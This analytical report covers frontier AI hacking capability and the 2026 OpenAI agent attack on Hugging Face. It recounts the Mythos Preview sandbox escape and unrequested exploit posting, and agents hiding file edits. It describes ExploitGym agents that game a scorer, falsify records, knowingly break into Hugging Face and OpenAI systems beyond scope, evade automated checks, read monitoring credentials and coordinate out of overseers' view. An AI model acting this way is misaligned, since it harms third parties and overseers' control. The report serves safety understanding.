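*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes results on ExploitBench, which outside researchers built from 41 past vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 with 21 of them. No other model gained full control with any of them using the same software, although one did with two of them using a private set-up. In one case, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that one of the benchmark's creators had discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex. Results showed a similar jump on ExploitGym,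 a larger benchmark that OpenAI's agents were working on when they attacked Hugging Face.

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to complete control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish the range. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing a known vulnerability from a description | 67% | 83% |
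| Firefox: writing an exploit, without the browser's sandbox | About 1% | 72% |
| ExploitBench: full control of V8 | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |
| The Last Ones: average steps completed | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| The Last Ones: complete attacks | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The two models differ most on tasks in which many steps must all succeed. We would expect this even if Mythos Preview were only moderately better at each step, because errors accumulate over a long task.

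Real companies are often harder to attack than these ranges. Nobody watches the simulated network, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and The Last Ones starts with the attacker already inside. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but didn't know whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, though it got stuck on the ordinary office computers rather than the industrial equipment.

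Hacking can also bring in money. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 real thefts from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. In a simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took the equivalent of $35 million, but the researchers had told it which contracts to attack. When Mythos 5 later had to find money on the open internet, it couldn't raise enough to buy a phone number.

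### Restricted release and the sandbox test

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model could on its own find and exploit zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that allowed only security work.

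In the best-known test of Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the model was placed in a sandbox, here meaning a closed-off computer that could reach only a few approved online services. A simulated user told it to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model developed a moderately sophisticated multi-step exploit, gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher. Then, without being asked, it posted details of the exploit on several obscure but public websites, apparently to demonstrate its success.

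The sandbox was separate from the more heavily protected computers that ran the model and held its parameters. The model did not reach those parameters, which it would need to run independently, or any of Anthropic's internal systems. Outside testers also found that Mythos Preview could get out of sandboxes with known flaws or faulty settings, but it found no new way out of one with up-to-date software and correct settings.

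Someone had asked the model to escape, so the escape is evidence of its skill. The public posts are more worrying for oversight, because the model revealed a security weakness without being asked. Staff saw related behaviour in earlier versions, which sometimes searched for credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give them and once edited files without permission, then kept the changes out of the record that people would check. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions, and is fairly confident that the model was using unwanted means to finish its tasks, not pursuing a hidden goal.

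The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that policymakers should consider not only misuse by criminals but also what such a model does when given a difficult goal and weakly enforced limits. Anthropic's own testing supports that concern. Anthropic ran 24 hours of alignment checks before letting staff use the model as an agent, but the checks missed its worst behaviour. Long sessions on networked computers are hard to imitate in a test.

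### HAWK, a measure of original work

The model's attack on HAWK is harder to explain as repetition of what it had read than an exploit of a known vulnerability, because nobody had published a similar attack. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or website is genuine. Its designers wanted it to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard.

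According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. It worked with one researcher, a theoretical computer scientist who was not an expert in the kind of mathematics behind HAWK and mostly gave advice on organising the work. Several copies of the model read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as unworkable, but another found a way to use it.

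The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that earlier researchers had not exploited. The attack effectively halves the strength of a key, so HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as before. For the smallest version, it cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$ operations, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time as three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The larger versions remain impractical to break.

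In *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Leiden University, which helped develop HAWK, acknowledges the weakness. Nobody had yet deployed the scheme.

A second result shows more clearly that the model needed urging to attempt a hard problem. Anthropic asked it to improve the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the standard method of encrypting data. At first it made no serious attempt, reported that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher, and proposed switching to a different one. A researcher sent a few short messages urging it to look for something worth publishing. Three days after the last message, it had the main idea for an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack is still far too slow to use, and two people needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct.

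The model had the mathematical ability but lacked the ambition, which a person supplied. This gap in agency is real but small in practice, since a few typed sentences were enough to fill it.

### How fast the skill is growing

AISI tracks progress with a version of METR's time horizon, which measures the security tasks models can complete by how long they take human experts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete tasks of less than ten minutes in early 2023 and of more than an hour by mid-2025. It estimated that this task length was doubling roughly every eight months or faster. Doubling every eight months means growing 2.8-fold in a year.

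By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both well exceeded that trend. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The figure for Mythos Preview is uncertain partly because the tasks are too short to show its limit. The longest takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI allows 100 million tokens on the ranges, and performance there was still improving at that limit. Many of the human times are also expert estimates, not measurements. The direction of the trend is much more certain than the figure for any one model.

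A later version of Mythos Preview did better on both ranges, finishing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones three times, so a second company had reached a similar level within weeks. Anthropic's newer models have improved further, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matches or beats Mythos 5 across its security tests.

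### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI uses a policy called the Preparedness Framework to decide what safeguards a model needs. Under this policy, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

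On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then still in development. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two long experiments that provided much of the evidence. In the first, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, ordinary research tools and a goal. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra could use up to 64 subagents. After 29 hours, it had an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that Anthropic's Firefox test had removed. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser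 lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. In the second experiment, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a well-protected operating system in less than 12 hours.

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that some of the vulnerabilities were in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given and instead used an older V8 vulnerability recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from 20 vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on this version, and it found and used two zero-days.

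Outside results were strong but less sweeping. Irregular, which also ran the test environment in Anthropic's incidents, gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In a separate set of exercises, Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks but only 52% of the time at evading detection, which AISI's ranges don't require.

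The definition of Critical refers to many hardened systems, but OpenAI's published experiments cover only one browser and one operating system. Irregular may also define "fully hardened" more strictly than OpenAI does. The evidence therefore supports the somewhat narrower claim that Astra can break into some of the world's best-protected common software without guidance. Because the rating is meant to trigger precautions, it makes sense not to wait for more evidence before applying it.

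The rating describes what Astra could do with the right tools and access, and is not a prediction that it will attack anyone. The rating requires OpenAI to have stronger safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules, encrypted stored copies of the model and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra to the public but at first limited the most advanced security work to a small group of testers.

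### Why a good programmer becomes a hacker

Kokotajlo's second question is whether training rewards the skill. Training to predict text does reward knowledge of how software fails, and Astra's memory of an old flaw in V8 probably came from vulnerability reports or corrected code in its training text.

Reinforcement learning on programming gives models practice in skills that hacking requires. To repair a program, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out where it does something its author didn't intend, try a change, study the result and try again. Finding a vulnerability requires nearly the same work. An exploit is also a program, and a computer can check whether it works, so an agent that has learned to keep trying until a test passes can develop exploits the same way.

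The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI also regards hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. The growth rates are consistent with this view. AISI's analysis of METR's data gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, close to the 4.7 months AISI found for security tasks before Mythos Preview.

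But similar growth rates don't prove a common cause. Developers could have added security exercises to training at the same time, and they don't publish complete lists of training tasks. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with programming tasks and one without, and compare how well they hack. Games seem a much less likely source of hacking skill, since the small model that Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained on a hundred games got no better even at repairing software.

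These models are evidently large enough, which answers the third question. Comparing the two versions of Mythos Preview helps answer the fourth, about the length of training. The earlier version succeeded in three of ten attempts on The Last Ones, and the later version in six. That difference could be due to chance, but the later version also finished a range that the earlier one had failed to finish. More training of the same model therefore seems to have added skill that AISI could measure within weeks.

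### Defenders have the same models

Finding a vulnerability is equally useful to someone who wants to fix it. Mozilla fixed the Firefox flaws in the browser's next version. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, which handles video on almost all devices. Automatic tools had checked the vulnerable line of code millions of times. Astra wrote reports on the flaws it had exploited, along with fixes for them. The attack on HAWK was found before anyone depended on the scheme, and finding attacks that early is the purpose of reviewing such candidates.

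Developers can also let defenders benefit from these models without giving attackers the same hacking abilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards that prevent ordinary users from hacking with it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes building the more capable Mythos 5 into security products whose users receive only its results, such as a repair or a warning.

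The advantage lasts only if fixes arrive in time. Anthropic says models now report bugs faster than people can check and fix them. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone who is slow to install it is exposed. ExploitBench gives models this same information.

In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months. Safeguards are unreliable for models whose parameters anyone can download, because users can run those models on their own computers. In 2025, such models were six to ten months behind the leading ones at hacking. AISI has since found a smaller gap, though it could not say whether downloadable models would match the leading models' latest jump as quickly.

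## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026

Cyber ranges and exploit-writing benchmarks measure only hacking, on systems set up for the purpose. In July 2026, without anyone asking them to, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which runs an online repository of AI models and datasets. Besides hacking, the agents worked on projects that lasted days and guessed how their work would be scored, and some talked others into taking risks.

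Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole episode from its beginnings in May. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did and wrote, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

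### The test and the two models

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, a model gets a program with a known vulnerability and must write an exploit that retrieves a hidden string, the flag. The instructions allow it to use only that vulnerability. This makes some tasks impossible, because not every vulnerability can be used to retrieve the flag. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%.

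About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on Sol. OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking to see what the models could do, as Anthropic and AISI had in their tests.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Each had its own closed-off computer without direct internet access, but they could all fetch software packages from the same internal server. The agents found one another and a way out through that server.

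### From the first alert to the shutdown

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26–27 June | In an earlier run of ExploitGym, agents take control of the package server. A security tool raises an alert, but staff let the run continue. |
| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic brings the server down. OpenAI discovers the intrusion and rebuilds the server, which erases the agents' messages. |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the test with tens of thousands of agents. |
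| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and begin leaving messages for one another. One of them starts the main message board late in the evening. |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and shares them. |
| 11 July | Agents read files on a Hugging Face server before dawn and run their own commands there by the afternoon. Hundreds join in. |
| 12 July | At about 01:30 many agents stop running at once. Others extend their access to more of Hugging Face's systems. |
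| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19 July | Agents take control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. An alert leads OpenAI to stop the test. |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and announces it. |

The main message board filled quickly, with 1,188 posts from 53 agents in its first three hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, though some only briefly.

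OpenAI had a chance to stop this earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that after an alert on 27 June, staff found agents leaving one another messages on the package server and using it to reach further into the network, but decided that the test did not need to stop. When OpenAI restarted the test in July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand how significant the agents' communication was.

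### Agency that outlasted single agents

Each agent's run ended when it used up its computation budget, but the message board allowed its projects to continue. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after the task. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The investigators call the second agent PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI removed part of its name from their text.

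PHASEONE[big] became the board's main organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, when other agents were coordinating the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

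The agents also developed rules for working together. They named owners for shared projects and could call for a hold or a veto. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared and its owner did not reply. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was allowed to write to that location. It looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. Another agent followed the same rules only in form, giving the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan.

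This is close to Amp(GPT-7), the imagined bureaucracy in which calls to a model pass notes and goals to one another. Kokotajlo assumed that people would build the bureaucracy, but here the agents built it from a server meant for something else, though their training in teamwork presumably helped. Cooperation also got them information that no agent could have obtained alone. An agent can't watch its own work being scored, because its run ends when it submits an answer. Some agents volunteered to finish early, which let the others observe the start of scoring.

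But the organisation was less effective than its size suggests. The agents' main project was to find a general way to fool the scorer, and they never found one during the week that Wijk and colleagues studied. They also put much effort into trying to predict when their computers would restart, and more than once announced a pattern that the next restart disproved. Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

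### What the agents knew about their situation

The agents knew that they were taking ExploitGym, that a program would score them and that their budgets would run out. Many correctly concluded that their tasks were impossible. They also worked out from traces on the package server that other agents were running in parallel, some on the same task.

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had discovered how to generate the correct flag for any task without exploiting anything. Most did not think this would be enough, because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version did not check this. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, any agent could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flag it had generated.

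The attack on Hugging Face therefore served no purpose, even for the agents. They hoped to find clues there about a check that did not exist. Some also thought Hugging Face might host the scorer or the programs they had to exploit, and the investigators could not find out why they thought so.

OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was real and that they had no permission to attack it. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." They had enough situational awareness to see that they should stop, as did Claude Opus 4.7 when it recognised a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 made a different mistake when it persuaded itself that the real internet was a simulation.

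The agents also seem to have paid little attention to the people who could stop them. They frequently reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but the investigators found only rare, weak signs that they reasoned about how to avoid a person noticing them. They also wrote their plans openly in their reasoning, which OpenAI could read. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring of agents' reasoning, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

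The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions, apparently to fool the scorer, and about 7% of those investigated succeeded in small tests.

### How agents persuaded other agents

Some of the board's experiments were likely to ruin the run of whichever agent carried them out. PHASEONE[big] assigned long-running agents as recruiters, and they looked for volunteers among agents that were nearly out of budget or had already seen the generated flag. The agents called those that had seen the flag "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to notice and fail them.

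The recruiters argued that a poisoned agent had nothing to lose and that the others had much to gain. An agent called KAM1196A promised to try an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its task, then asked for a two-hour delay. Another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away the rest of its budget, but that fairness and the value to the others favoured going ahead, and it apparently did. Another agent still had a very large budget when it received the message "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". It agreed, reasoning that its own prospects might already be close to zero.

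The recruiters' main argument was false, since the poisoned agents could still have passed, but the recruiters believed it too. Their listeners were easy to persuade because most were copies of the same model and many already wanted to help the group. In Hackenburg's petition experiments, the extra signatures likewise came mostly from people who already agreed with the cause.

The incident therefore provides little evidence about whether such agents could persuade people. The clearest opportunity came when an agent gained access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset. It asked the board for permission, but another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent dropped it. The agent that objected had found the Hugging Face credentials and made the first break-in, so it seems to have regarded manipulating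 a person as worse than breaking into a company.

### What the agents broke into

The agents used previously unknown vulnerabilities in the package server and in Hugging Face's software, along with credentials that people had carelessly left in public. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's website, and gained administrator-level access to one of its clusters, or groups of connected computers. They also obtained credentials for its cloud services, private network and internal messaging, and copied four private code repositories. They went from running their first command on a single worker to having high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

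The attack also affected others besides Hugging Face. The agents took over a security-testing application that a customer was running at the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack. They also stored files in someone's account on another service, which OpenAI has not named.

These results settle part of a question that AISI's tests had left open. Unlike the attackers in The Last Ones, these agents began outside the network they attacked. They first had to get out of a closed test environment, and the company they broke into had a security team, which detected them and shut them out only after about two days. OpenAI (2026) concluded in its first statement that abilities seen in tests carry over to the real world. The attack is weaker evidence of what one agent could do, since hundreds were sharing discoveries and trying different approaches at once.

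The damage seems to have been limited. According to Paubox, Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models, datasets or software packages. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. The agents downloaded a private file from a related security benchmark, but there is no sign in either account that it helped them fool the scorer.

### What the agents wanted

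OpenAI's first statement described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution for ExploitGym, and its technical report likewise says they tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues give a different explanation. They had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment and list the reasons each one gave, allowing several per agent.

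| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified the scorer as the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records as the main reason for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not check these classifications closely, but other evidence supports them. The researchers told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents could already generate every answer but lacked a way to make the answers look legitimate.

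In both explanations, the agents wanted a passing score, but that motive doesn't as easily explain why they wanted to help other agents. Agents regularly shared tools and discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some used the last of their budgets to write up their work for others. One agent called this altruistic. Only 21 of the 100 agents gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack, so the wish to help may have mattered more to how the board worked than to the decision to attack. Stated reasons can also be misleading, as Turpin's experiments with biased models showed.

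Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues checked 10 to 30 records in detail for this and found no agent that had concluded the attack was allowed. Most carried on anyway. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

At least one agent recognised that another had uploaded malicious datasets, called this malicious activity and refused to take part. Another chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's computers because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials. Between three and six agents considered telling a human, but none did. Some decided that it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Agents sometimes posted their doubts on the message board, as if its users had the authority to decide.

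### How much power they gained, and how they lost it

The agents had access to Hugging Face's internal systems for about two days, from early on 11 July until 13 July. They became much less organised well before Hugging Face shut them out. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large group of agents stopped running at the same moment. By early that day, all 11 agents that an AI analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs but don't know which one. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI was trying to stop the attack, which the company did not yet know about.

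The remaining agents did little to resist. When their credentials stopped working, some assumed that a service was down and waited for it to recover. One posted a notice that the credentials no longer worked.

On 19 July agents also gained power over OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the agents ran on a third model, from the same family as Astra. They used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to the package server. From there they gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud. Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

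These agents were far from having what Kokotajlo calls "powerbase ability", the ability to take over a leading AI laboratory. But they gained control of some of the computers on which a laboratory tests its models, and access to credentials for software that monitors them. Most of this happened after the monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

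OpenAI regained control fairly quickly once it acted. Over the following night, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 areas of the package server that the agents had used for messages. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model, and later encrypted the stored copies. Neither account describes any agent copying its parameters elsewhere or trying to prevent its run from ending.

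### An outlier or a warning?

OpenAI's report calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. It classifies the behaviour as reward hacking, or earning reward without doing the task as the designers intended. On this reading, the agents broke into Hugging Face while cheating on a test.

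OpenAI has good evidence that these conditions mattered. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, and agents were more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. When OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and software that surround its public products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts about 17,600 recovered agent actions but similarly argues that they "do not make a rogue AI", and that what the models did should be distinguished from what the systems around them permitted.

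Cotra was much more alarmed. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one we will get. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* ranks it among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI and describes a hypothetical attack by a similar group of agents on banks, hospitals or utilities.

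Calling the attack an outlier is hard to defend. Broken tasks are common in AI testing, and companies want agents that are persistent and cooperative. Agents had been improvising message boards during OpenAI's training since May, and they rebuilt one within two days of the restart in July. Mythos 5 agents had also begun to cooperate in AISI's exercise. The July collaboration was unusual in its scale. But OpenAI's own report warns elsewhere that organisations should expect coordinated attacks by AI agents in the near future, which doesn't fit well with treating this one as an outlier.

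"Reward hacking" better describes what the agents were after. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would have had little reason to sacrifice its run so that strangers could pass a test. But the term describes the agents' goal more than their means. Two thirds of the agents in the sample gave shared infrastructure or credentials as a reason to join, and many of these had only a vague hope that more access would prove useful. This illustrates Carlsmith's point that power is useful for a wide range of objectives. Pursuing even a modest objective, a passing score on a benchmark, led hundreds of agents to seek control of other people's computers.

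### The limits of the outside investigation

Most of what the public knows about the agents' reasoning comes from Wijk and colleagues, who worked under tight restrictions. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI agreed on seven questions with them and limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

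OpenAI could remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' text, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They state that, apart from the removals they point out, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that worry about discouraging future invitations affected some of their decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions.

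Critics object that this was not an independent investigation in the usual sense, because OpenAI chose the scope, could edit the result and will decide whether to invite anyone next time. Some want the law to require access after serious incidents, as it does after plane crashes. The criticism of the terms seems right, but it is less clear that the terms distorted the findings, since OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them much more data each time.

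The investigators' reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, may have mattered more. They used it because the records were far too long for three people to read. Sol made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators also could not question the research model itself, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

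These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. To check how complete their records were, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agents behind them. They found the agent for 99, so the account of who communicated on the main board is well supported. The findings about why agents joined the attack depend much more on Sol's judgment. The failure to find serious attempts to deceive people is the least certain result, because a model that missed or withheld evidence of such attempts would have produced the same result.

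Both accounts lack important information. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. That prompt could show how far the instructions encouraged them to keep going whatever the consequences. The outside investigators did not examine the intrusion of 19 July, so the description of how agents gained control inside an AI company comes only from that company.

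## What training had rewarded before the Hugging Face attack

The only account of how training produced the agents' behaviour comes from OpenAI, because the outside investigators could not look into it. After the attack, OpenAI's researchers used AI monitors to search millions of records of models in training and in tests, checking the models' reasoning, actions and answers for misbehaviour. Kokotajlo's second question is whether training rewards a given skill, and for most models we can only infer the answer. In this case, OpenAI found particular training episodes in which breaking into something had earned a reward.

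### How a broken task teaches an agent to break in

On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete using files on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access and could not get them. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task, but its training runs are so large that it can't catch every missing file or faulty setting. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to break into the package server, one of the few tools it had, but failed.

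In another training task, an agent was rewarded after a similar search. It had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a particular last-updated time, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings and found that its browser had far more permissions than it needed. It used them to take full control of the machine and change the time.

OpenAI hasn't published the details of its training method, but the method NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Ultra, with its groups of sixteen attempts, helps to show why such an episode matters. In a simple version, training compares each attempt's reward $R$ with the group's average $\bar{R}$:

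$$A = R - \bar{R}$$

A positive $A$ makes the actions in that attempt more likely, and a negative $A$ makes them less likely. If the task is impossible and all sixteen attempts fail, every $A$ is zero and the model learns nothing. If one attempt gets round the rules and earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 1/16, so $A$ is 0.94 for that attempt and −0.06 for each of the other fifteen. If eight other attempts had solved the task honestly, $A$ would have been only 0.44 for the attempt that got round the rules and for each honest solution.

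An agent that correctly reports that the task is broken and then stops is among the fifteen, so training makes honest stopping slightly less likely. The problem also grows with ability, because a model that can't break out of anything learns nothing from a broken task, while a better hacker sometimes succeeds.

This can also happen when a task is possible. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send test inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with those of its own version. It found a flaw in the set-up that let it reach the hidden copy itself, and submitted that copy as its answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the agent's reasoning, in which it briefly wondered whether this was allowed, then wrote, "We just need solve. Fine." The agent received a high reward, and training reinforced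 what it had done.

So programming tasks can also teach hacking directly, because occasionally an exploit itself earns the reward.

### What rose during training

In one training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack, agents probed their surroundings more and more often, searching for hidden files or grading code, inspecting network settings and testing the limits of their tools. OpenAI reports that cheating more broadly also rose, though the vast majority was milder, such as finding the answer on a public website or in an older version of the code. Developers can't simply penalise all of this, because good programmers also look for existing solutions.

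We would expect such a rise if reward was strengthening the behaviour, but the rise doesn't prove that it was. Models get better at most things during training, so these agents may simply have found more openings. OpenAI had also tuned its monitors after the attack to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in it. In its summary, OpenAI says only that the reinforced probing "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. Retraining the model without rewarding the break-ins would be a stronger test, but OpenAI does not report having done this.

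The attack provides some further evidence. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. Each was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a task that some model had solved.

Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to use the board, and OpenAI concludes from this that persistence can lead agents towards forbidden methods. Some of the agents were allowed far more reasoning than any customer gets. But an agent that runs for days also has more chances to come across the board than one that stops after an hour, and an agent that can solve its task tends to stop early, which may explain part of the link.

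### Cooperation without the collaboration tool

OpenAI trains its leading models to work in teams, using a collaboration tool that lets a model start a few subagents and exchange messages with them. In rare cases, agents without the tool found substitutes for it during training. One agent would leave a note on a shared system, often just as a memory aid. Others would find the note, infer that other agents were present, and start using the same place to communicate.

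On 12 May an agent that needed a file from a protein database left a note on the package server asking for it, although it thought this would probably not work. By the next day other agents were finding such notes. The agents didn't need to hack the server to write them, because OpenAI had given them a shared login.

OpenAI believes the habit generalised from practice with the collaboration tool, where working with other agents helps. It also found that, over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level while the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

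These results only partly fit OpenAI's explanation. If reward had just strengthened the model's tendency to communicate, the overall rate should have risen too. The rate stayed level, which suggests that the model already had this tendency when the run began and then learned to make more use of it. Later agents may also have found more to read and more worth passing on as notes accumulated on the server, even if the model had not changed.

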